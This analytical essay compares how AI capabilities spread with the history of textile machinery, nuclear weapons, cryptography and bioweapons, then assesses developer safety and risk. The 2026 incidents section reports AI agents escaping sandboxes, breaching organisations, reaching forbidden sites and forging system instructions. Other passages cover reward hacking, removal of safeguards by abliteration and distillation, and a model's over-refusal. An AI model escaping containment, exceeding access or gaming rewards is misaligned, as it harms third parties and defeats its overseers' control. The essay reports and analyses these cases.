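Governments tried to control the spread of important technologies long before AI. Britain restricted the export of textile machines for almost 150 years, and the United States guarded the atomic bomb and later limited the export of strong encryption. All three spread anyway, encryption almost at once and the others over years or decades. By contrast, some determined attempts to make biological weapons failed, even though much of the science was in print.

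### Textile machinery

Parliament first banned the export of a textile machine, the frame for knitting stockings, in 1696. Over the next century it extended the ban to machines for wool, silk and cotton, then to models and plans of them, and made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad. A recruiter faced a £500 fine and a year in prison for each worker, and twice that for a second offence. A worker who ignored an official warning to come home lost his property in Britain.

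The most valuable secret was Richard Arkwright's system for spinning cotton by water power, which he had installed in a mill at Cromford in Derbyshire by about 1771. Arkwright's frame let one unskilled worker spin 96 threads at once, according to Housman's *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*. American manufacturers tried to copy it and failed. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, owned a spinning frame that two Scotsmen had helped build. According to City Journal, the Scotsmen had seen Arkwright's system but had no real experience of running a mill, and the frame worked badly.

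Samuel Slater had worked from the age of 14 for Jedediah Strutt, Arkwright's partner, and had supervised the construction of a new mill. In September 1789 he left England disguised as a farmer. He took no drawings, because customs agents searched passengers bound for America. American Heritage's *Father Of Our Factory System* describes how he reached Brown's workshop in January 1790, rejected the machines he found there and rebuilt Arkwright's from memory with a local wheelwright and an ironworker.

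Slater's first trial failed because cotton piled up in the carding machine, which combs the fibres straight before spinning. He decided that its teeth were too far apart and gave way under pressure, so he and the man who had made them beat them into shape. The mill produced its first yarn on 20 December 1790, about 19 years after Cromford but only 11 months after Slater arrived.

Departing staff spread the knowledge within the United States, as they do among AI developers today. Slater had insisted that the mechanic who built his machines give a bond not to describe or copy them. But American Heritage counts 165 mills in Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Connecticut by the end of the War of 1812, many of them started by Slater's former employees. Housman gives 167 textile mills for Rhode Island alone in 1815. Although the two counts are hard to reconcile, either one shows that the industry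 had grown enormously in 25 years.

Atlas Obscura treats the story of Slater as a lone hero as partly a myth, and also credits local craftsmen, existing technology and Brown's money. In 1824 a parliamentary committee found that many other able artisans had also gone abroad despite the laws, and that stopping a determined one was "extremely difficult, if not impossible", according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. Parliament lifted the ban on their emigration that year.

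Britain banned the export of many machines until 1843. According to American Heritage, British agents and the navy intercepted almost every shipment of machinery to America in the 1780s. But in an 1841 speech, printed in Hansard as *Exportation of Machinery*, Mark Philips, MP for Manchester, reported that smugglers charged an average premium of 25 percent to get the machinery for a whole cotton mill out of the country. One exporter had shipped 500 blades for finishing woollen cloth as "chaff cutters". Another told officials that his machine would leave within 24 hours whether or not they gave him a licence.

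Philips took the smugglers' prices from a pamphlet by machine makers, who wanted to export freely and so had a reason to make the ban look useless. But The Spectator reported that witnesses who opposed repealing the ban also admitted that machinery left the country easily.

Customs officers found it hard to tell forbidden machines from permitted ones, as a member of parliament told the Commons in 1825 (Hansard), and exporters could send a machine out in pieces. The rules also undermined one another. After 1824, mechanics could emigrate and manufacturers could freely export most machine-making tools, but not finished spinning machines. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) concluded from the Board of Trade's records that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time.

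William Gladstone, then the minister for trade and later prime minister, calculated that the ban by then cost foreign manufacturers little. According to Hansard, opponents of free export had themselves put the cost of machinery at no more than 5 percent of the value of the finished goods. Gladstone estimated that after freight and import duties, British machines would save a foreign buyer 5 to 10 percent on machinery, which works out to 0.25 to 0.5 percent of the value of the goods. Even paying the smugglers' 25 percent would have added only about 1.25 percent to the cost of the goods.

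The ban had also created a competitor in Belgium, whose machine makers exported £69,000 worth of machinery in 1834 and averaged £146,000 a year over five years, partly by serving customers who would have preferred to buy from Britain. By the 1830s the restrictions achieved very little. They may have helped to protect the British lead in the two decades before Slater, though American manufacturers also lacked skilled mechanics then.

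Britain nevertheless remained the largest cotton producer for a long time after everyone could buy its machines. In 1913 it still had nearly 40 percent of the world's cotton spindles. Gregory Clark's *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987) compares cotton mills around 1910. One worker in New England did as much as 1.5 workers in Britain, 2.3 in Germany and nearly six in India, China, Japan or Greece. So New England, an early follower, had overtaken Britain in output per worker, while others with access to the same machines were far behind.

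Training a frontier model resembles setting up one of these mills, because an experienced team avoids mistakes that no written description mentions. The comparison fits theft poorly, because a smuggled spinning machine still needed skilled people to install it and run it well, whereas a thief can run stolen weights without knowing how to train a model.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. It tried to keep the technology to itself through secrecy, control of uranium supplies, and a 1946 law that stopped it from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, its wartime partner. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that a trust run by General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium.

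The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted 49 months. Most American experts had expected it to last longer. Groves told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years. An intelligence estimate from that October, quoted in a history on the CIA website, put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and this forecast barely changed until the test.

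Groves was right about the obstacles. The shortage of uranium and the ruin of Soviet industry delayed the project more than the physics did. But he underestimated how much Stalin would sacrifice to overcome them, including the needs of an impoverished population. Stalin also took heavy industry from Central and Eastern Europe.

Spies helped the Soviet atomic bomb project in two ways. During the war they obtained a British report that said a bomb was feasible, which made Stalin think seriously about resuming nuclear research, according to The New York Review of Books. OpenAI's announcement of o1 similarly helped its rivals by showing them what was feasible. Spies inside the American bomb project later gave the Soviets technical details. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, couldn't tell his colleagues where the information came from. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995),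 drawing on the historian David Holloway, says he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and the physicists did the work themselves.

Espionage brought the first Soviet atomic test forward by a year or two, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Without it, the test would have come in 1950 or 1951 instead of 1949. Spies therefore cut the time to a Soviet bomb by roughly a fifth to a third. The Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium and build reactors.

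The next three states took longer:

| State | First test | Years after the United States | Main outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | Espionage |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 7 | Wartime work on the American project |
| France | 1960 | 15 | A few scientists from the project's Canadian branch |
| China | 1964 | 19 | Soviet technical aid until 1960 |

British scientists helped build the American bomb and brought their practical skill home, but Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union did. It did not decide to build one until 1947, and it first needed its own reactors and processing plants.

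As with textiles, the capability spread long before the gap closed. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who compile estimates of nuclear arsenals, put the American stockpile in 1955 at about 2,400 warheads and the Soviet one at about 200. Those 200 already threatened cities within range, although the Soviet total didn't overtake the American one until the late 1970s.

### Why so few states built the bomb

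In March 1963, when there were four nuclear states, President John F. Kennedy said he could imagine a world with 15, 20 or 25 of them in the 1970s. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes him as "haunted" by the prospect. Almost fifty years later there were nine, according to the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2012).

Kennedy had relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reproduces. McNamara thought that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He expected many others to follow because the cost might fall to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time. The modern argument that cheaper training will multiply the number of AI developers is similar.

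Four of the eight eventually built nuclear weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its six bombs. Pakistan and North Korea, which weren't on the list, built them too.

The forecast was wrong mainly because most states that could build the bomb didn't want it enough. The study estimated that Canada could test one within a year or two, sooner than Sweden or Israel, and that Japan could do it in five or six years. It also rated Canada's and Japan's motivation as very low, and neither has ever tested one. Documents edited by Burr show that State Department analysts made a similar mistake about West Germany and Sweden, but their worries about China and Pakistan were better founded.

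A 1985 American intelligence review concluded that governments had weaker reasons to build the bomb than analysts had once thought, and that the drawbacks of trying had grown. Nuclear power had become less attractive. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Alliances with the United States offered some of these states protection without a bomb of their own.

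Lavoy gives much of the credit to the US government, which made non-proliferation a priority under President Lyndon Johnson. The U.S. State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* had recommended negotiating treaties, influencing individual governments and setting a good example. It is hard to separate the effect of these measures from that of low demand, because the alliances that gave the United States influence over its allies also reduced their need for a bomb.

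Detection also helped, because making fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) usually takes large plants, and a test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive dust. According to Burr, Truman received the first report of unusual radioactivity over the northern Pacific 11 days after the Soviet test. Inspections were less reliable. India used supposedly peaceful facilities to make the explosive it tested in 1974.

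Stolen designs helped Pakistan develop nuclear weapons. In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He left in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the suppliers. Pakistan still needed roughly a decade to produce weapons-grade uranium, and it first tested a bomb in 1998.

A country that bought centrifuge designs and parts could save years of research and still fail at the engineering. From the late 1980s A. Q. Khan's network sold them to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received plans for a warhead but never had more than a few centrifuges working. It gave up the programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments stopped a ship carrying parts for it. Iran, which had a much stronger engineering base, announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium,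 nearly 20 years after its first purchases.

Advanced chips resemble uranium in that a few suppliers control something every builder needs. But even the best-designed bomb needs kilograms of fissile material, whereas an AI developer short of chips can wait for better methods to bring today's frontier capabilities within its reach. Several governments also gave up the bomb in exchange for security guarantees, but few would give up AI on those terms because it has so many civilian uses.

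### Strong cryptography

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a very long number, can read it. Until 1996, US law listed strong encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Companies needed a licence to export it, and for most software sold to the public, the government allowed only short keys of 40 bits.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to break a message protected by a 40-bit key, using idle computers. American customers could use 128-bit keys. Breaking one at the same speed would take 2⁸⁸ times as long, or about 7 × 10²⁴ years.

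Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") in June 1991. People put it on the internet, and it was soon in use abroad. Academics had published the mathematics in the 1970s, and the program ran on an ordinary home computer. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of exporting a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

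Zimmermann's supporters also found a legal way to export PGP. The export rules covered software on a disk but not in a printed book, so MIT Press published PGP's source code on paper in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of a newer version and turned them back into a working program.

Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling their own encryption. A 1999 survey from George Washington University, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the US government removed most controls on mass-market encryption and publicly available source code.

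For anyone who looked for strong encryption, the American lead lasted weeks at most after PGP's release. Export controls had more effect on other users. Through most of the 1990s, foreign users of American web browsers generally got the version with weak encryption, because companies could export it without trouble. That probably made surveillance easier. It also left a security flaw, since many websites still accepted the old export keys in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

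Model weights are software too, and Meta could not recall LLaMA's, just as the government could not recall PGP. But the encryption methods the government was trying to contain were already in university libraries, whereas a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers is protecting something nobody else has. Also, if a model takes several data-centre GPUs to run, not everyone who copies its weights can use them.

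### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it didn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's real size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. A treaty without inspections evidently couldn't stop a determined state, and biological laboratories were much easier to hide than plants for making fissile material.

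Even this huge programme struggled to reproduce its own work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which examines the anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in what is now Kazakhstan. The factory's staff had written procedures from a site that already made the weapon, but they still needed about four years, and help from experienced people, to make the process work in a new plant. Secrecy slowed the programme because it kept scientists in separate sections from learning about one another's mistakes.

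The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but no such experience. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried several times to attack people in the Tokyo area with botulinum toxin and anthrax. Nobody is known to have died, and the anthrax turned out to be a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

The cult was more successful with sarin, a nerve gas that its chemists made from published information. Its sarin attacks killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995, though its large-scale sarin factory never worked properly. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), concluded that chemical weapons had been easier for the group than biological ones, and that its difficulties came partly from a lack of practical skill.

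One group's failure doesn't show how hard the task is for others, and this cult was badly organised, with a leader who often valued loyalty above competence. But the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 fit the same explanation. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked with anthrax for years at an army laboratory. He died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

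The history of biological weapons gives some reason to expect that an inexperienced group with a stolen training recipe would waste a lot of time and compute. However, software engineers can test a change and see the result within hours or days, so they can acquire practical skill faster than people in a secret weapons laboratory. The history is also a poor guide to the use of finished models, which require far less skill to use and can answer some of the questions that would otherwise need an experienced colleague.

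### What broader studies found

In all four cases, governments tried to restrict something, so they aren't typical of how technologies spread. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over almost two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner. Comin and Martí Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) puts the average lag at well over a century for mechanical cotton spindles, about 50 years for the telephone and less than ten for the internet.

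The later study also measured how heavily countries used each technology after it arrived. Poor countries have been getting new technologies sooner and sooner after rich ones, but the difference in how heavily the two groups use them has grown. AI capabilities can likewise spread without the gap closing. Both studies mostly concern products that somebody wanted to sell, so they are a better guide to AI models on the open market than to capabilities that a leader withholds.

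Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that which states adopt a new military technology or method depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force must reorganise. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a new way of fighting, so very few navies have used them well. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require less reorganisation, which favours rich states. Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for an established group to accept, and Horowitz finds that it spread mostly among newer groups, while older ones such as the Provisional IRA avoided it.

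On his account, frontier training should stay with a few rich organisations that can coordinate large research teams and clusters. Running an open-weight model takes little money and hardly any reorganisation, so it should spread quickly. Careful use in a large company or an army should spread more slowly, because staff may have to change how they work.

### Placing AI among these cases

Five features account for most of the differences in how fast earlier technologies spread. A technology spread slowly if it needed a scarce physical input, depended on tacit knowledge or was easy for outsiders to detect. It spread quickly if it was cheap to copy and many people wanted it.

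| | Physical bottleneck | Tacit knowledge | Ease of copying | Detectability | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery | Weak | High | Moderate | Low | High |
| Nuclear weapons | Strong | High | Low | High | Low in most states |
| Strong cryptography | Almost none | Low | Very high | Low | High |
| Biological weapons | Weak | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Training a frontier model | Strong, but weakening for any given capability | High | Low | Fairly high | High |
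| Model weights | Almost none | Low | Very high | Low | High |
| Using a model | Moderate for the largest models | Low | High | Low | Very high |

Frontier training has a physical bottleneck, as nuclear weapons do, but it also has strong commercial demand, as textile machinery did. A month-long run on 100,000 H100s needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, at 700 watts each, so outsiders can find the building, although they can't see what it is computing. A run that repeats an older capability on 1,000 chips is much harder to spot. The bottleneck and the demand together suggest that frontier training should spread faster than the bomb did, but only among organisations with a lot of chips.

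The best AI followers were six to eight months behind the frontier in 2026. The first Soviet bomb came 49 months after the American one, and American cotton spinning was about 19 years behind Britain's. The AI followers already had engineers, chips and paying customers, whereas Moses Brown was still looking for a competent mechanic and the Soviet Union for uranium.

Model weights are closest to PGP in ease of copying. They start out under better control because a closed developer wants to keep them to itself, while Zimmermann wanted everyone to have his program.

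The use of AI models spreads fastest of all, because a customer needs only a phone or laptop. The developer can see what customers ask and can close their accounts, while the makers of spinning machines never had such control over the mills that bought them. But selling access to a model does more to help rivals copy the technology than selling a product used to. Britain freely exported cotton yarn, and foreign weavers used it to compete with British cloth. They couldn't learn to spin from the yarn, whereas a rival AI company can train its own model on the answers a developer sells.

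## Whether capabilities reach less careful actors

The argument's last premise is that some actors who gain a capability after the leader will be less careful with it. These actors may be followers who train their own models, people who modify open-weight models, or customers who use a model through its owner's service. Customers are by far the most numerous and the easiest to control.

### What control remains

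A customer's questions go through the owner's servers, so the owner can filter dangerous ones, add a safeguard quickly or close an account. Some owners let customers partly retrain a model, but Pilz and colleagues note that the owner can still supervise how they use it. This control is weaker when the owner doesn't know who the customer is, as with the fake accounts behind the alleged distillation campaigns.

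Someone who downloads an open-weight model escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Developers usually protect a hosted model by training it to refuse some requests and running separate filters that check questions and answers. The filters stay on the developer's servers. The trained refusals come with the weights, but CAISI warns that users can remove them, for instance by "abliteration", which suppresses the internal pattern associated with refusing. A company that runs the model itself also has to set up its own access controls and logs, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out, but a criminal won't set them up.

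Distillation can also remove a model's built-in limits. The company CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which refuses or whitewashes questions that are sensitive in China. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the original model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new one described them. Most people would call that an improvement, but limits on dangerous requests may be just as easy to remove.

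A developer can't recall weights once they are public, as Meta found when LLaMA leaked. It has to act beforehand, by withholding the weights or leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

The leader has no control over a follower that trains its own model. That follower can protect its service as well as the leader does, and its government can require it to. If it publishes the weights, though, everyone who downloads them controls how their copy is used, so one careless developer can supply the model to thousands of users who take few precautions.

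### Pressure and independent decisions

Safety tests take time, and a developer that is behind has less of it to spare. If it is six months behind the leader and spends two more months on tests, it releases its model eight months behind, when customers may want something better. The leader can delay its own release by two months without this risk, as long as nobody overtakes it in that time.

A shrinking lead also puts pressure on the leader. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as arguing that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approach certain danger thresholds, in some cases by making the promise depend on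 what competitors do. Followers can therefore make leaders less careful even before catching up.

More developers also means more independent decisions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for the world, but each has to estimate whether the step would do more good than harm. Because any member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone.

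Suppose that the true value of publishing a model's weights is V, which is negative, and that each developer's estimate is V plus a random error. If F(x) is the chance that the error is below x, a developer wrongly judges publication to be a good idea with probability p = 1 − F(−V). With N developers, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, each developer has a 16 percent chance of publishing by mistake. The chance that at least one publishes is about 50 percent with four developers and 97 percent with twenty.

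The unilateralist's curse is worst when nobody can undo the action. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and no later decision by more cautious landowners could reverse their introduction.

Developers who know about the curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, the best rule for four developers is to act only if the estimated value is at least 1, rather than whenever it is above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people often overlook this and wrongly assume the curse affects every kind of decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, since much progress came from people who defied the majority.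 Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as the main lesson.

Neither objection helps much with AI developers. A company that publishes a model gets the publicity and the customers, while any harm falls mostly on other people, so it has reason to be less cautious than the well-meaning actors in the theoretical model. But followers can see what happened after the leader released a similar model, so they don't have to guess.

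### More developers, more accidents

The same formula gives the chance of an accident. If each developer independently has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident among three developers is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 percent. Among twenty developers it is about 33 percent. Over ten years, the chance rises to about 45 percent for three developers and 98 percent for twenty.

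The 2 percent is invented, and the chances are unlikely to be independent, because developers train their models in similar ways and run into the same problem, reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. In 2016, an OpenAI program playing a boat-racing game circled repeatedly, hitting the same three targets, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Colville finds in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese developers described reward hacking throughout their 2026 technical papers. Alibaba's Qwen team called it "an inevitable consequence" of training hard towards an imperfect goal.

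Suppose half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw that causes accidents everywhere in the same year. The chance of at least one accident falls to 4 percent for three developers and 19 percent for twenty. But the average number of accidents stays the same, at a combined total of about 0.4 a year for twenty developers, and more of them happen in the same year.

The risks are probably unequal as well. If three leaders each have a 2 percent annual risk of an accident and the other seventeen developers each have a 4 percent risk, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 53 percent. If the seventeen have weaker models and a risk of only 0.5 percent each, the chance is 14 percent. Adding developers raises the total risk in every case, but the size of the increase depends on how careful the newcomers are and how powerful their models are.

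### How leaders and followers compare

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on safety. These are the overall grades from its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and its July 2026 edition, with the July grades for safety frameworks. A safety framework sets out the precautions a developer would take if its models reached particular capabilities.

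| Developer | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

The gap between the top three and everyone else is large, and it grew in those seven months. Neither nationality nor a shortage of chips explains it. The three developers that failed are American, Chinese and French. xAI trained Grok 4 with far more compute than OpenAI probably used for GPT-5, yet the panel found no sign that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

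The grades partly measure openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern what a developer tells the public, so a company that tests its models thoroughly but discloses nothing would do badly. The top grades are also poor, and no developer got better than a D+ on plans for preventing a catastrophe from very advanced AI.

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, but they have legal duties that American developers lack. The reviewers in December said China's rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents give its companies stronger basic accountability in some areas, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

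Chinese developers rarely publish safety tests either. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine of those 31 had a result published at or before launch. There is no equivalent American count for comparison, and many of the releases were probably minor versions that few developers anywhere would test separately. SemiAnalysis' more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

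In government tests in July 2026, CAISI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get round its safeguards. It also resisted all 31 public attacks designed to hijack a model through emails and documents. But it never refused the ten tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, which state no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

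In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Such refusals also hinder security staff, who need help with the same tasks. UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

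So capabilities do reach developers who are, on average, less careful. The followers in these comparisons publish less about safety, and their models give more help with dangerous tasks. Several followers also release their model weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

### The accidents of 2026

The worst known accidents of 2026 nevertheless happened at the leading developers. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. The agents escaped their sandbox, a closed-off environment, through an internal software-download tool that had internet access. OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of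 some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Even UK AISI reported an incident in August, after a test in which it had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters.

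The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its July grades don't reflect any of this. A developer can have the best safety documents and still configure a test badly. Leading developers also have the most capable agents and probably run more of them, so the same mistake can do more damage at a leader than at a follower.

No Chinese developer has disclosed anything comparable. According to Colville, Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all reported agents that looked for answers outside the test environment. DeepSeek's model reached the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a sandbox made by the UK government's institute. The American company Frontier Security ran that test on its own, using the institute's free software.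 Colville describes the sandbox as misconfigured because it let the model reach GitHub and other selected sites. Using access that the sandbox allowed is a much less serious failure than breaking into another company.

Disclosure may still explain part of the difference. Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. American companies have no general duty to tell the public either, and people learned about the July break-in from Hugging Face before OpenAI published its account. A Chinese victim might have found it harder to speak up.

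### Careful followers

Some developers behind the frontier became more careful during 2026. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest flagship model.

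Z.ai acted before the Chinese government proposed, in October, to ban exports of AI that can attack critical systems, but the other three may have acted mainly because of that proposal. The motive hardly matters to potential victims, but the developers may stay careful only as long as the government presses them. Their caution also came too late for models already in circulation. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

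Z.ai's two weeks don't seem to have been enough. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six versions, at roughly $1,000 each.

Open weights also have benefits. Defenders can use open-weight models to check code and investigate break-ins without sending confidential files to another company. Outside researchers benefit too. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Z.ai, but it needed versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. The low price helps small companies, and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) warns that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt firms that can't afford American ones.

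OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with strong hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 did badly on ExploitBench. OpenAI competes with these models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks before his warning. But the Firefox result came after both statements and supports his warning.

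### Better models for defence

If the leader lets defenders use its best model first, they can look for weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic does this with Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected organisations for defensive work. Whether the head start is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can repair the weaknesses they find.

Suppose attackers get an equally capable model L months after the defenders. The defenders need f months to find a flaw, r months to repair it and u months to get the repair to users. They finish in time if

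f + r + u < L.

Open-weight models are six or seven months behind frontier models on cyber tasks. If defenders take two months to find a flaw, one to repair it and two to distribute the repair, they finish at least a month before open-weight models catch up. But if the flaw is in a hospital machine that gets new software every two years, the repair may not arrive until month 27, which leaves the machine exposed for about 20 months.

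The Firefox result complicates this, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. They then need only a model that can work backwards from the repair, which GLM-5.3 can already do, rather than one good enough to find the flaw. Protecting users who are waiting for an update takes faster updates, not a better model.

A lead also does little for people who don't use it. Kimi K3 completed an attack on the simulated network once. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if someone gave it a way in, though the simulation had no defenders who might notice. Such companies need basic protection more than the newest model.

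Defenders still have a good chance in cyber security because software is easy to change. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its users have installed the update, nobody can use that flaw against them, however good the attacker's model becomes.

Defence against biological weapons is much slower. Even if the leader's model designed a vaccine in an afternoon, defenders would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of people, and the disease could spread in the meantime. In the formula, a better model shortens f and part of r but hardly affects u. Defenders also cannot prepare for every possible agent in advance, the way they can search a program for flaws.

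The most dangerous biological tools might not be developed first at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues point out that an early version of the protein-folding program AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, at most a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. That is about 70 hours on one H100, or less than $200 at October's rental price. A small specialised model that helped someone design a pathogen could be just as cheap to train, and the leaders' advantage in compute would not stop less careful actors from building it.

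## What restricting access can and cannot achieve

Every restriction on AI blocks some of the routes by which a capability spreads and leaves others open, and a follower needs only one. Suppose a group could get a dangerous capability in two months by theft, in six by distillation, or in nine by training its own model. Perfect security for the weights would then delay the group by four months, and blocking distillation as well would add three more. Blocking distillation alone would achieve nothing, because theft would still be faster. These numbers are invented, but the main instruments differ in much the same way:

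| Instrument | What it slows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds in law | Very large training runs without oversight | Smaller runs that later reach the same capability |
| Chip controls | Large clusters in the targeted countries | Small clusters, distillation, finished models |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Large rentals by suspicious customers | Owned chips, small rentals, front companies |
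| Security for weights | Theft | Hiring, distillation, independent training |
| Limits on publication | Copying methods from papers | Hiring, rediscovery |
| Release to selected users | Misuse of the service, distillation | Theft, rivals' own models |

### Chips, clouds and publications

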